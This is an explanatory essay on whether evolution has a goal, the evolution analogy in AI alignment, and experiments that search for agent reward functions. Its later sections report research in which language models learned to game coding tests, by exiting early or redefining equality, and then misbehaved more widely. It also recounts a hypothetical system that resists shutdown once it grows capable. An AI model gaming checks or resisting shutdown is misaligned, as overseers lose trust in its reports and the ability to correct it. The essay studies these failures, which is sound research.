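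The claim that the difference will keep growing also assumes that people will accept any substitute that satisfies a drive. One of dynomight's readers doubts this, because most people would happily eat sweets without calories but would be horrified by the idea of raising an artificial child, or taking a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. People may have inherited or learned a resistance to substitutes for the things that matter most to them. Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined treatment would avoid this resistance, because the parents would still have a real child and lose only the DNA.

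## Whether evolution has an objective, and whether it resembles AI training

Yudkowsky and Soares treat natural selection as a process with one aim, spreading genes, and people as creatures who never adopted that aim. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether selection maximises anything at all. Paternotte (2020) separates the question of whether selection itself tends to maximise something from the question of whether it produces individuals that act as if they were maximising something. Organisms could act this way even if selection itself maximises nothing.

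### How selection can lower average fitness

Suppose the animals in a population hunt in pairs, and each inherits its behaviour from its only parent. Two cooperators share the work and the catch, and each raises three young. A defector that hunts with a cooperator saves its strength, takes the food and raises five young, while the cooperator raises none. Two defectors catch little and raise one each.

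While everyone cooperates, everyone raises three young. A defector that appears by mutation raises five, so its behaviour becomes more common. Let p be the share of cooperators, and suppose that the animals pair up at random. A cooperator then raises 3p young on average, and a defector raises 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The defector is ahead by 1 + p, which is positive however few cooperators remain, so they keep getting rarer until they are gone. The average for the whole population is

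p × 3p + (1 − p) × (1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

| Share of cooperators | Young per cooperator | Young per defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 (for a first mutant) | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | none left | 1 | 1 |

Selection alone has reduced everyone's number of young from three to one. Real animals often hunt with relatives or meet the same partner again, and either can protect cooperation. But the problem is general. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2016) draws on more than fifty years of models in which an animal's fitness depends on which genes are common. In these models, average fitness does not reliably rise, and the population rarely settles where average fitness is highest.

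Average fitness can fall even when every combination of genes has a fixed fitness, as in Moran's 1964 model with two genes. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helps a parent can harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes. Average fitness rises reliably in the simplest models, which have one gene, random mating and fixed differences in survival.

A famous theorem seems to contradict all this. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated that a population's average fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of gene effects that simply add up. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness should never fall. For a population with separate generations, Birch gives the theorem as

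ΔW = σ² / W

where W is the average fitness now, σ² is the additive genetic variance in fitness, and ΔW is a change in the average.

The formula gives the rise in the average that would occur if each type kept raising the same number of young, as the hunters illustrate. When half of them cooperate, cooperators raise 1.5 young and defectors raise 3, so the average is 2.25 and the variance is 0.75² = 0.5625. The formula gives a rise of 0.5625 / 2.25 = 0.25. In the next generation, a third of the animals are cooperators. If cooperators still raised 1.5 young and defectors still raised 3, the average would be 2.5, which is 0.25 higher. But because there are now fewer cooperators, cooperators raise only 1 and defectors about 2.33, so the actual average falls to 1.89.

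The theorem is therefore true, but it describes how average fitness would have changed if each gene's effects had stayed the same. George Price proposed this reading in 1972, and some biologists take that hypothetical change to be the part of the actual change that selection causes. Birch disagrees because selection also made cooperators rarer, which lowered everyone's success. Birch also argues that it adds nothing to say that selection raises average fitness while the genetic environment stays constant, because in such cases selection can't act without changing that environment.

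### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Conflict can also arise inside a single body. An animal that carries two versions of a gene normally passes each to half of its young. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half of the sperm or eggs. Suppose a driving gene reaches 90% of a male's young but makes him father 20% fewer. For every 100 young an ordinary male fathers, this male fathers 80, and 72 of them inherit the driving gene. A normally transmitted gene would reach 50 of the ordinary male's 100 young. The driving gene therefore spreads while it is rare, even though the males carrying it reproduce less.

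Some flowering plants carry mitochondrial genes that stop them making pollen. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, usually pass to the next generation through seeds and not through pollen. A mitochondrial gene therefore loses nothing when the plant stops making pollen, and it leaves more copies if the plant makes more seeds instead. The plant's other genes lose one route to the next generation, because pollen carries them too.

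In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha uses this example to show that a plant's traits do not always serve the plant. Wilson, in a review of the book, adds the case of red fire ants. Workers with one genotype decapitate queens with a different one, probably after recognising them by smell, which helps the workers' version of the gene to spread.

*Genetic dissent and individual compromise* compares an organism to an arbiter among the competing interests of its genes. The organism can be well adapted overall even if none of its traits is the best possible.

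### The organism as a maximising agent

Ecologists nevertheless often predict behaviour successfully by working out what would maximise an animal's fitness, as with the great tits that came within 5% of the best possible food intake. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this practice a mathematical foundation. Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* starts from Darwin's argument that inheritance and differences in reproduction can produce the appearance of design. Biologists now describe inheritance and reproduction with equations for changing gene frequencies, and the apparent design with optimisation and game theory, which treat the individual as an agent that maximises something. Grafen set out to prove that these two descriptions fit together.

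Grafen, in *The formal darwinism project in outline*, stresses that biologists who speak of maximising fitness do not mean that a population climbs steadily towards some peak. This answers part of the objection based on the hunters. When everyone defects, the population's average fitness is as low as it can go, but an animal that switched to cooperating would raise no young instead of one. Each animal is therefore maximising its own fitness given what the others do, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

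Grafen proved several links between selection and this kind of individual optimum. For example, if every animal already does the best thing available to it, selection has no differences in fitness to act on, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. If the animals differ in fitness, genes associated with higher fitness become more common.

The original proofs, from 2002, assumed that there was no mutation or meiotic drive, that all individuals faced the same problems, and that no animal's fitness depended on what others did. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction. He still left out cases like the hunters, where the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, argues that selection in such cases typically doesn't maximise average fitness,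 and probably doesn't maximise anything closely related. Other biologists have suggested treating the rest of the population as part of each animal's environment. There is then still a best behaviour, but which one it is may change every generation.

Birch's main objection uses sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, the fitness of people with no copy is 0.8, with one copy 1, and with two copies 0.2. Selection then brings the sickle-cell version to a fifth of the gene copies in the population and holds it there. With random mating, 64% of people have no copy, 32% have one and 4% have two, so only about a third of the population has the fittest combination.

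Suppose that every member of the population starts with exactly one copy. They all have the best combination, so there are no fitness differences for selection to act on. But a quarter of their offspring inherit no copy and another quarter inherit two, so average fitness drops from 1 to 0.75 in one generation. Birch concludes that Grafen's links are sound but don't show that a population will settle in a state where its members are doing as well as they can.

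Peter Hammerstein replies by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. Details of its genetics may bring it to several temporary stops, but new mutations can eventually move it on. In the sickle-cell case, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would do this. Birch accepts the reasoning but points out that the process needs a lot of time in a stable environment. The assumption that an organism maximises its fitness is therefore least reliable soon after its surroundings have changed, as they have for hatchlings on lit beaches.

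In his 2018 book, Okasha distinguishes treating organisms as agents from treating selection as an agent. One can treat a cactus as an agent that wants to survive, with its spines as a strategy against animals that eat it. According to Wilson, Okasha accepts this when an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. Okasha thinks that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. He finds no general theoretical reason to think that selection maximises fitness, so anyone who says that a trait is well adapted needs evidence about that trait. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha likewise holds that organisms can pursue goals even though the process that produced them has none.

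Wilson thinks unity of purpose is a matter of degree. People have conflicting motives and still count as agents, so a plant with a few disruptive genes might count too. This makes it harder to say when biologists should switch from treating the plant as the agent to treating its genes as agents, but it gives no reason to treat selection as an agent.

Some traits were never selected for. In a 1979 essay, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared them to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Spandrels are a by-product of resting a dome on rounded arches, though the mosaics at St Mark's fill them so well that they look designed for the purpose. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists too readily invent a purpose for each feature of an organism. The human chin, for example, may be only a by-product of how different parts of the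 jaw grow.

The best defence of agent language is that it helps people reason. Gardner (2019) points out that people easily solve some logical problems when the problems are about agents with goals, but find the same problems very hard in any other form. Biologists who think about what an organism is trying to do may notice patterns they would miss in a table of gene frequencies. This is a good reason to use agent language when looking for explanations, provided someone then checks whether selection could have produced the trait.

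### What fitness measures

Tooby and Cosmides had a different reason for caution. They argued that an adaptation's design reflects what worked for ancestors in the conditions where it evolved, not what would work now. This is what they meant by saying that organisms execute adaptations instead of maximising fitness, a remark Yudkowsky popularised in AI safety.

Sotala, who doubted that contraception was a good example of mismatch, also denies that fitness was ever the target of selection. In his view, selection acts on particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it does so. Suppose that dark mice leave 1.2 times as many young as pale mice on black lava, but only 0.8 times as many on sand. These figures give the direction and strength of selection on fur colour in each place, but they are not evidence that selection was aiming at fitness in both.

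*Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of this view. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under each one. This would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

Sotala's example is bacteria that can make a toxin and its antidote. In some conditions selection favours bacteria that make both, and in others it favours those that save energy by making neither. A critic compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents may stop working against stronger ones, but the program is still learning to win. Similarly, the critic argued, the bacteria need different traits at different times, but selection always favours reproduction. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program rewarded for winning until it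 wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again.

The critic is right that the same count of gene copies determines what spreads on lava and on sand, but this count isn't an objective in the engineer's sense. Singh and colleagues wrote a formula for fitness before any of their simulated agents lived, and could have replaced it with another. Nobody chose the count of gene copies, and no separate step in nature applies it, because variants that leave more copies become more common without one.

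The phrase "evolution wants" is harmless when it stands for a longer statement of that sort, and misleading otherwise. "Evolution wanted rats to seek salt" can mean that rats with a salt appetite survived shortages more often and left more young. But "Evolution wants what is good for the species" is false of the hunters. "Evolution wanted people to use their intelligence to spread their genes" is also misleading. As far as anyone knows, no ancestral population included people with that motive, so selection could not have favoured it.

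None of this affects the weaker argument about mismatch, which doesn't depend on selection having an aim. Sotala accepts that argument but rejects a stronger one, that evolution trained humans towards one clear goal and they then diverged far from it. The stronger argument is the one people most often apply to AI.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some AI system will eventually start to do well far outside the situations it was trained in, and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it may not need training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers. But he predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

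His central analogy is human evolution. He argues that people became able to reason about genes but kept their old motives, a point he and Yudkowsky also make in their later book.

Soares also explains why competence should spread further than good behaviour. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards general competence. That competence can serve almost any goal, and he sees no similar pressure towards the goal the designers had in mind. Greater competence could even undo earlier training. He imagines a company that uses video games to train a system to let certain characters remove it from the game. Once the system becomes far more capable, it works out that it can't achieve its goals after a shutdown, and it begins to resist being shut down.

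Sotala's critic gives a version of the argument that does not require evolution to have had a single goal. Some drives are close to fixed behaviours, such as blinking. People have to work out how to act on others, such as curiosity and the fear of death, so the same drives can lead to completely new behaviour. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same drives later learned how microbes work, set up international campaigns and eradicated smallpox.

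Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If an AI system's drives extended to new situations like this, he thinks its makers would generally be happy with the result. This is a fair answer about smallpox, but it depends on the drives being good to begin with. The critic's example still shows that behaviour can change greatly even when drives stay stable.

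Soares mentions people who answer that selection optimises unintelligently, or that the human advantage came from culture, but he chooses not to argue with them further in that essay.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made both points central to a reply in 2023. He argued that evolution produced a sudden jump in human abilities because its two loops were wasteful in a peculiar way, with nearly everything an animal learned being lost when it died. Once humans could use culture to pass on a useful share of what they learned, each generation could build on the last, and abilities grew much faster than selection could have improved them.

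To show how much learning was going to waste, Pope supposed that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

2 × 31.6 million × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

The sum is correct, but the rate of two updates per second is a guess. Nobody has a clear definition of a single update in a brain, where huge numbers of connections change at different speeds. This hardly matters for Pope's argument, because a brain that made only one update a minute, 16 waking hours a day, would still make about seven million in 20 years, while selection advances by one generation.

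His next step is weaker. He supposes that one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters culture, and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This treats one update in one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection, which sorts through the genes of an entire population. The fraction is also invented, and if it were one billionth, the two speeds would be nearly equal. History is better evidence for his conclusion. Farming, writing and space flight all appeared within roughly the last 500 generations, too few for selection to have redesigned the brain.

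AI developers waste much less learning than this. They usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which compares the network's output with a target and slightly adjusts each of its internal numbers to reduce the error. These adjustments remain in the network that people later use. Training therefore corresponds to an animal's learning during its life, while evolution corresponds to the developers' choice of network design, training settings and reward.

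Developers also spend most of their computing power on a few large training runs rather than on searching through millions of small ones. Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. OpenAI predicted some of the model's performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computing power as the final run, so a new way of learning would not have an enormous amount of wasted computing power to put to use.

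Pope's other objection concerns desires. He compares ancestral and modern humans to two separate training runs with different data, whereas people often describe humans as one system trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Modern people inherit much the same reward circuits as their ancestors, but their brains learn from birth in a world with sweets and contraception. The difference between ancestral and modern humans is therefore poor evidence for how one trained network will behave after its surroundings change.

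This is a strong objection to using falling birth rates to estimate how far an AI system will depart from what its makers intended, but it does not show that a trained system will keep the right goal. In the example from Hubinger and colleagues, the program that learned to reach red doors could pursue the wrong goal in a new maze after a single training run, without any counterpart to evolution. Researchers can test directly whether a particular system does this.

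Pope thinks most current methods for making AI systems behave well will keep working as the systems become more capable, perhaps with some adjustment. He still thinks progress could be rapid if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data. The second possibility worries him more, because what a model learns to value depends heavily on its data. A commenter found his account of early humans plausible but asked why abilities jumped again after large numbers of modern humans came together. If the cause was something general about intelligence, the human case might still be relevant to AI.

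### Supervision and long reasoning

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews this argument and replaces the comparison with evolution with one he considers better, which he finds both reassuring and worrying. He also describes the view opposite to Soares's, that good behaviour generalises further than competence. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI system does on its own. If a programmer checks all the code a system writes, she can correct it when it misunderstands what she wants. A system that spent months working out new science alone would get no such correction, and its goals would have to remain sound in situations nobody had anticipated. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, although he suggests some approaches that might work.

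Since Pope wrote his reply, developers have used reinforcement learning much more to train language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Often the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. One reader suggested that this brings back the two loops, because the model works through many steps on a hard problem without supervision before the outer process makes a single correction based on the result.

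Another reader, whom Pope had persuaded to give up the comparison with evolution, saw two important differences. Training can change the model based on what it wrote along the way, whereas selection cannot encode an animal's experiences in its genes. The model also keeps what it has already learned, including a good deal about what people value, instead of starting from scratch each time.

The ratio of inner to outer steps is very different too. A model that wrote 100,000 words before each reward would take 100,000 inner steps for each outer step, less than a ten-thousandth of Pope's figure for the brain. The model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while it writes, so it learns only in the sense that later words can draw on earlier ones. When training rewards a correct answer, it makes all the steps that led to it more likely, so the outer loop changes the reasoning itself.

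AI training would resemble evolution more closely if models kept lasting notes between tasks, because the notes could accumulate as human culture does. The reader who saw the differences also expected developers to move away from having models reason in ordinary language, since it may not be the best medium for every problem. It would then be harder for people to see what a model was learning to pursue and to correct it.

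Even so, most of this happens inside a model whose reward someone else has set. Within AI development, evolution most resembles setting that reward. Engineers often set the reward function by hand, but some researchers have a program search for it.

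## Searching for reward functions in artificial agents

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) had a program search for useful drives for a simulated agent, then tested the drives it found on a task the search had not used. Another test gave the agent a loophole that had not existed during the search. Singh and colleagues had scored their reward for opening boxes only in the world where they found it, so Metoyer's experiment comes closer to showing what selected drives do in a new situation.

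### Four needs and twelve numbers

The agent moves around MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. Each attempt at a task is an episode. The agent has four needs, and a different event relieves each one: seeing a view for the first time in an episode, picking something up, putting something down, and operating a door or a box.

A need has a level h, which starts at 0.5 and always stays between 0 and 1. At every step the level changes to

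h + g − s × e

where g is the rate at which the need refills, s is the relief that the event brings, and e is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 if not. The agent's total drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

with a weight w for each need. The reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it, plus any reward from the task itself. The sodium-starved rat's reward worked in much the same way, with salt in place of keys and doors. A weight can also be negative, and then the agent loses reward when the event happens.

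Each candidate reward function was defined by a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each of four needs, twelve numbers in all. Two programs searched for good values, trying 120 candidates each. One drew candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, which draws ten at a time and shifts the next draw towards those that did best. Six agents learned from each candidate, three on each of two tasks. Metoyer then re-tested the top three candidates from each program and kept the best one from each.

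In the reward that CMA-ES found, the need to pick things up has a weight of 0.632 and a relief of 0.633. The first pickup lowers this need from 0.5 to zero and earns 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.158. The need never refills, so later pickups in the same episode earn nothing. The same is true of putting things down and operating doors. Only the need for new views grows back, and this growth slightly reduces the agent's reward at each step until it sees something new.

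The drive rewards in an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. For this reward the starting drive is about 0.64, so an agent can never collect more than that from its needs. An earlier paper by Metoyer, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), mentions a proposal to use limited rewards like this for safety, because they give an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

### A task the search had not used

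In both training tasks, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal square in one task and pick up a box in the other. The held-out task has several closed doors. The key is in a side room, so the agent must open that room's door before it can unlock the door in front of its target.

Metoyer trained 20 new agents on each task with each of five rewards. The score is the average success rate over all of training, so agents that learn early score higher. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 20 agents had reached a success rate of at least 90% by the end.

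| Reward | Held-out task | Training task with goal square | Training task with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Task reward plus a bonus for novelty | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Drives found by random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Drives found by CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

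With the task reward alone, agents hardly ever completed the held-out task, so they had almost nothing to learn from. The drives that CMA-ES found raised the average from 0.004 to 0.457. That is good evidence of transfer, but only four of the 20 agents became reliable.

The hand-designed drives did much better on this task, and all 20 agents solved it. Metoyer had designed these drives so that only picking up a key counted as a pickup and only opening the locked door counted as opening a door. Metoyer suggests that agents with the searched drives used up their need to work doors on the first door they came to, which left no reward for the locked one. With the hand-designed drives, the need to open the locked door kept refilling until the agent opened it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the hand-designed drives differed from the searched ones both in which events counted and in how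 the needs refilled, so either could explain the better results.

On the box task, the hand-designed drives counted any pickup and any door, and only one agent in 20 solved it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* had already found that these drives did not help exploration after accounting for the subgoals Metoyer had written into them.

CMA-ES had no clear advantage over random search on the training tasks. Metoyer suggests that a good reward mainly needed positive weights on both pickups and doors, and no refilling of either need. A random draw meets each of these four conditions half the time, so about one candidate in 16 meets them all, and 120 draws should include seven or eight. CMA-ES also seems to have picked some candidates that had been lucky. Its best candidate scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 when Metoyer retested it with new random seeds, while the three best random candidates all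 improved.

The paper is a single-author preprint that uses one held-out task and one learning algorithm. Its experiments were small, using about $30 of rented computing. However, Metoyer published the plan for the main tests before the search began, so they were not chosen to suit the results.

The held-out task was a new instance, in the sense used for the animals. The search had included its keys and doors, but the agent now needed them in a new order.

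### A free reset

MiniGrid has an action that normally does nothing. For the loophole test, Metoyer made it set all four needs to zero without a penalty. An agent that used it on the first step would get the whole 0.64 at once without touching a key or a door, much as a sweetener satisfies a taste for sugar.

Metoyer trained 40 more agents on the task with the goal square, using the drives from CMA-ES, and gave half of them the reset. The 20 agents without the reset all solved the task, with an average score of 0.829. Only four of the 20 with the reset solved it, and their group's average was 0.136. That is lower than the 0.286 for task reward alone, though the two groups used different random seeds and Metoyer had not planned a formal test of the difference.

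Towards the end of training, the agents used the reset button on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their behaviour was still close to random, whereas agents without the reset had become decisive. They also gained little by resetting, collecting an average of 0.637 from their drives per episode, compared with 0.592 without it.

Part of the damage probably occurred because, once an agent had used the reset, its drives no longer rewarded it for picking up the key or opening the door for the rest of the episode. It then had only the task reward to guide it to the key, and the other agents had learned little from that reward. Losing the drives' rewards would not explain a score below that of task reward alone, so if that difference is real, the reset must also have interfered with learning in some other way.

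In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents with the hand-designed drives learned to use a similar reset and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned them more. Capping the drive reward did not prevent this, because the reset was still the easiest way to collect that reward.

### What stays useful when the controls change

Researchers can also have a neural network learn the reward function. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained such a network over many simulated lifetimes. Each agent started with random behaviour and learned from the network's rewards. To train the network, they calculated which small changes to it would have led the agent to collect more task reward over its whole life.

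In one world, the agents could visit three objects, A, B and C. One of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and they swapped values every 250 episodes. The network learned to start giving negative rewards for the agent's current behaviour a few episodes before each swap. The agent became less committed to its favourite object and adapted quickly when the values changed. The first swap was new to every agent, but the network had learned from many earlier lifetimes with the same schedule.

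Zheng and colleagues also ran tests in a world where each object kept its value throughout a lifetime. They reversed the controls, so that left became right and up became down, or added four diagonal moves. They also replaced the agents' learning rule with Q-learning. The task was still familiar, but the reward network's training had included none of these changes. Its rewards still helped new agents learn. The network rewarded changes in the agent's situation, such as reaching an object, regardless of the moves that led to them.

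For comparison, the researchers also tested two methods that passed on trained behaviour instead of a reward. One did better than the learned reward when nothing had changed, because its agents did not have to learn from scratch. Both did badly when the controls were reversed. A mouse that inherited a route to a particular hedge would have a similar problem if someone moved the hedge, but an inherited taste for fat would still help it find seeds.

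The outer loop can also choose the learning rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that developed a learning rule using only toy environments. The rule then worked reasonably well on Atari video games, which are far more complex and were not used to develop it. Much of the same team published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in 2025. According to Metoyer's summary, a population of agents in many environments produced a rule that beat existing ones on Atari games and beat several of them on benchmarks that were not used in the search.

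These rules apply more widely than a drive for doors because they determine how an agent learns from any reward. For the same reason, a better rule can't make up for a badly chosen reward. If a free reset is available, a better rule might only help the agent find it sooner.

### Rewards for language-model agents

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, apply reward search to language models that carry out tasks. In their system, DERL, a small language model writes reward formulas, and each formula is used to train a separate copy of a larger model. The small model is rewarded according to how well these copies do on tasks set aside for validation, so it gradually learns which sorts of formula work.

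The formulas combine parts that people have written. For household tasks, g₁ is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The parts g₂, g₃ and g₄ are average marks for its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A simple rule gives these marks by checking whether each action fits the label the model gave it, such as "planning". One of the formulas DERL found was

g₁ + g₂ × g₃ / 2 − g₄ / 3

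A successful attempt with marks of 0.5, 1 and 0 would earn 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation with six task types. In the hardest test, the search and the training used four types, and the researchers tested the model on the other two. A model rewarded only for success completed 29.7% of the new tasks, and one rewarded with a plain average of the four parts completed 30.5%. The best published hand-designed reward reached 56.3%, and the formula from DERL reached 65.0%. A version that changed the formula during training reached 76.4%.

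Metoyer's agents trained on the held-out task, which tested whether the drives could teach an unfamiliar task. Cheng and colleagues' models got no training on the new types, so their results show how well behaviour learned under a searched reward carries over. It sometimes carried over poorly. In a simulation of school science experiments, the version with changing formulas completed 98.2% of familiar tasks but only 31.3% of new types.

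The search also corrected some bad rewards. Some of the first formulas penalised success, and a model trained on one of these completed none of the checking tasks. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, the researchers deliberately reversed one part of the reward so that it penalised correct formatting. The small model learned to give that part a negative weight, which turned the penalty back into a reward. It could do this because the researchers measured success separately from the reward. But finding one formula took 40 to 128 training runs, and people still had to write the parts.

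Other systems let language models write the whole reward as computer code. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 simulated robot tasks. It compared its rewards with expert-written ones on six of the tasks, and its rewards did clearly better on most of those six. But it chose each reward for one task and tested it again on that task, changing only the random seeds. The result shows that a search can find a good reward for a known task, but it gives little evidence about new tasks.

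### When a loophole is part of the training

There was no reset when Metoyer selected the drives. Loopholes can also be present from the beginning, and training then rewards any agent that finds them. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system gets its reward without doing the task as intended.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to reward hack affects a language model's other behaviour. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in Anthropic's own training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

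Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with four openly available models. They gave the models programming problems that they could pass by cheating. A program could quit before the tests ran, with a code that signalled success, or it could change the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison came out true. In one version, the researchers described the cheats in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings.

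The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In another version, the researchers taught the models about the cheats using about 70,000 invented articles and similar documents. Two of the four models then learned to cheat, and in one run the model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague. The same model misbehaved 2.5% to 5.5% of the time on the other tests with reported figures. In two models, the documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour before any training by reward. The replication therefore supports the finding that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but not that it always does or that it spreads evenly.

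*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same connection, with misbehaviour rising only in runs where the model learned to cheat. Presenting cheating as compatible with good behaviour in the training instructions, a method called inoculation prompting, greatly reduced the problem. Models trained this way that learned to cheat scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. One possible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only to cheat, without also becoming the sort of system that ignores its instructions.

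*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to teach models the same view of cheating through invented documents. The models came to express the view and kept to it when challenged, but this did not protect them from the wider misbehaviour. A model's stated view of a reward can evidently differ from what the model learns from that reward.

### What a designer can choose

Natural selection could not prepare turtle hatchlings for hotel lights before hotels existed, but a designer can imagine a loophole that does not exist yet and include it in the search. Metoyer recommends doing this with foreseeable exploits such as the reset, and the drive formula shows how it might help.

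Suppose that the needs for new views, pickups and doors each have a weight of 0.3, and that a fourth need, for putting things down, has a weight of −1, no relief and no refill. The level of the fourth need then stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does, so it normally has no effect. But a reset on the first step would bring all four needs to zero. The fourth need would lower the reward by 1 × 0.5² = 0.25, and the other three would raise it by only 3 × 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.225, a net loss of 0.025. Metoyer's search could have tried a reward like this, but the training tasks had no reset, so the fourth need had no use. Nobody has tested whether agents would learn well from this reward.

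A designer can also predict some failures. Metoyer calculated the 0.64 from the winning weights before any agent had used the reset, and predicted from its positive sign that learning would collapse. Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting the formulas their system finds before using them, since they are short enough for people to read. A reward stored in a large neural network would be much harder to check.

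Including a loophole helps only if agents can't raise their measured success by exploiting it. Metoyer scored the drives by whether agents finished the task, and an agent could not open a door by resetting. In the coding experiments, the reward came from tests that the models had learned to pass by cheating. If a search had used the same tests to compare rewards, it would have favoured the rewards that best taught models to cheat.

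Metoyer also recommends selecting rewards on tasks that differ in structure, for example with several doors or with useless objects. Both of the original training tasks needed one key and one door, so a drive that rewarded only the first door did no harm. With more varied tasks, the search might have favoured a need for doors that returns after being met. The search would still cover only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to include.

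Designers must also decide how much to specify. Naming the locked door made the held-out task easy, but a designer must know the task in advance to name the important events. General events such as "any door" apply to more tasks but give weaker guidance. Zheng and colleagues warn that even a small mismatch between a hand-written reward and the designer's intention can have serious consequences, so naming more events is not automatically safer.

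A designer can also change the reward while a system is still learning, whereas evolution changes an animal's drives only in its descendants. On the new household tasks, changing formulas during training worked much better than keeping one formula, though it made almost no difference on the new science tasks. Once a system is in use, someone has to notice that the reward is failing, and a new reward affects the system only if it keeps training. Behaviour it has already learned may remain. Sometimes it is simpler to change the surroundings, by removing the reset or switching off the lights on the beach.

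### Drives or written principles

In 2025 Byrnes argued that reward design should be a research field in its own right. In his view, researchers have put far more work into how agents learn than into which rewards would make a very capable agent treat people well. He expects such an agent, if trained on most of the rewards in use today, to pursue its goals ruthlessly. People also learn from inborn rewards, and most come to care about others. So he thinks researchers should find out how rewards such as sympathy and the pleasure of approval work, and whether an artificial agent could have something similar.

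Metoyer's results give some support to the call for research, since a single extra action made a drive fail after it had worked on every earlier task. They don't show that social drives would be more robust. By Byrnes's own account, people can escape sympathy by looking away, which works much like a reset.

Others think that language models make innate-style drives unnecessary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them. Turner argued that genes can't refer to concepts a brain has yet to learn. Developers don't have that problem, because a language model has already learned a great deal about honesty and kindness from text, so they can refer to these concepts directly in a sentence.

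Inoculation prompting is good evidence for this view, since changing the wording altered what models learned from the same reward. The British replication is evidence against relying on words alone, since its models were asked not to cheat but were rewarded for cheating, and they learned to cheat. Feedback and written principles also have to be turned into a reward to train a model this way, and the model might then learn to satisfy the judge without following the principle.

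The two sides partly have different systems in mind. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that would learn most of what they know by trial and error, as animals do, rather than starting with human ideas absorbed from text. Those agents could not understand a written principle at the start of training, so something simpler would have to guide them until they could. Today's language models start with those ideas, but the choice of what to reward matters more as more of their training comes from reward.
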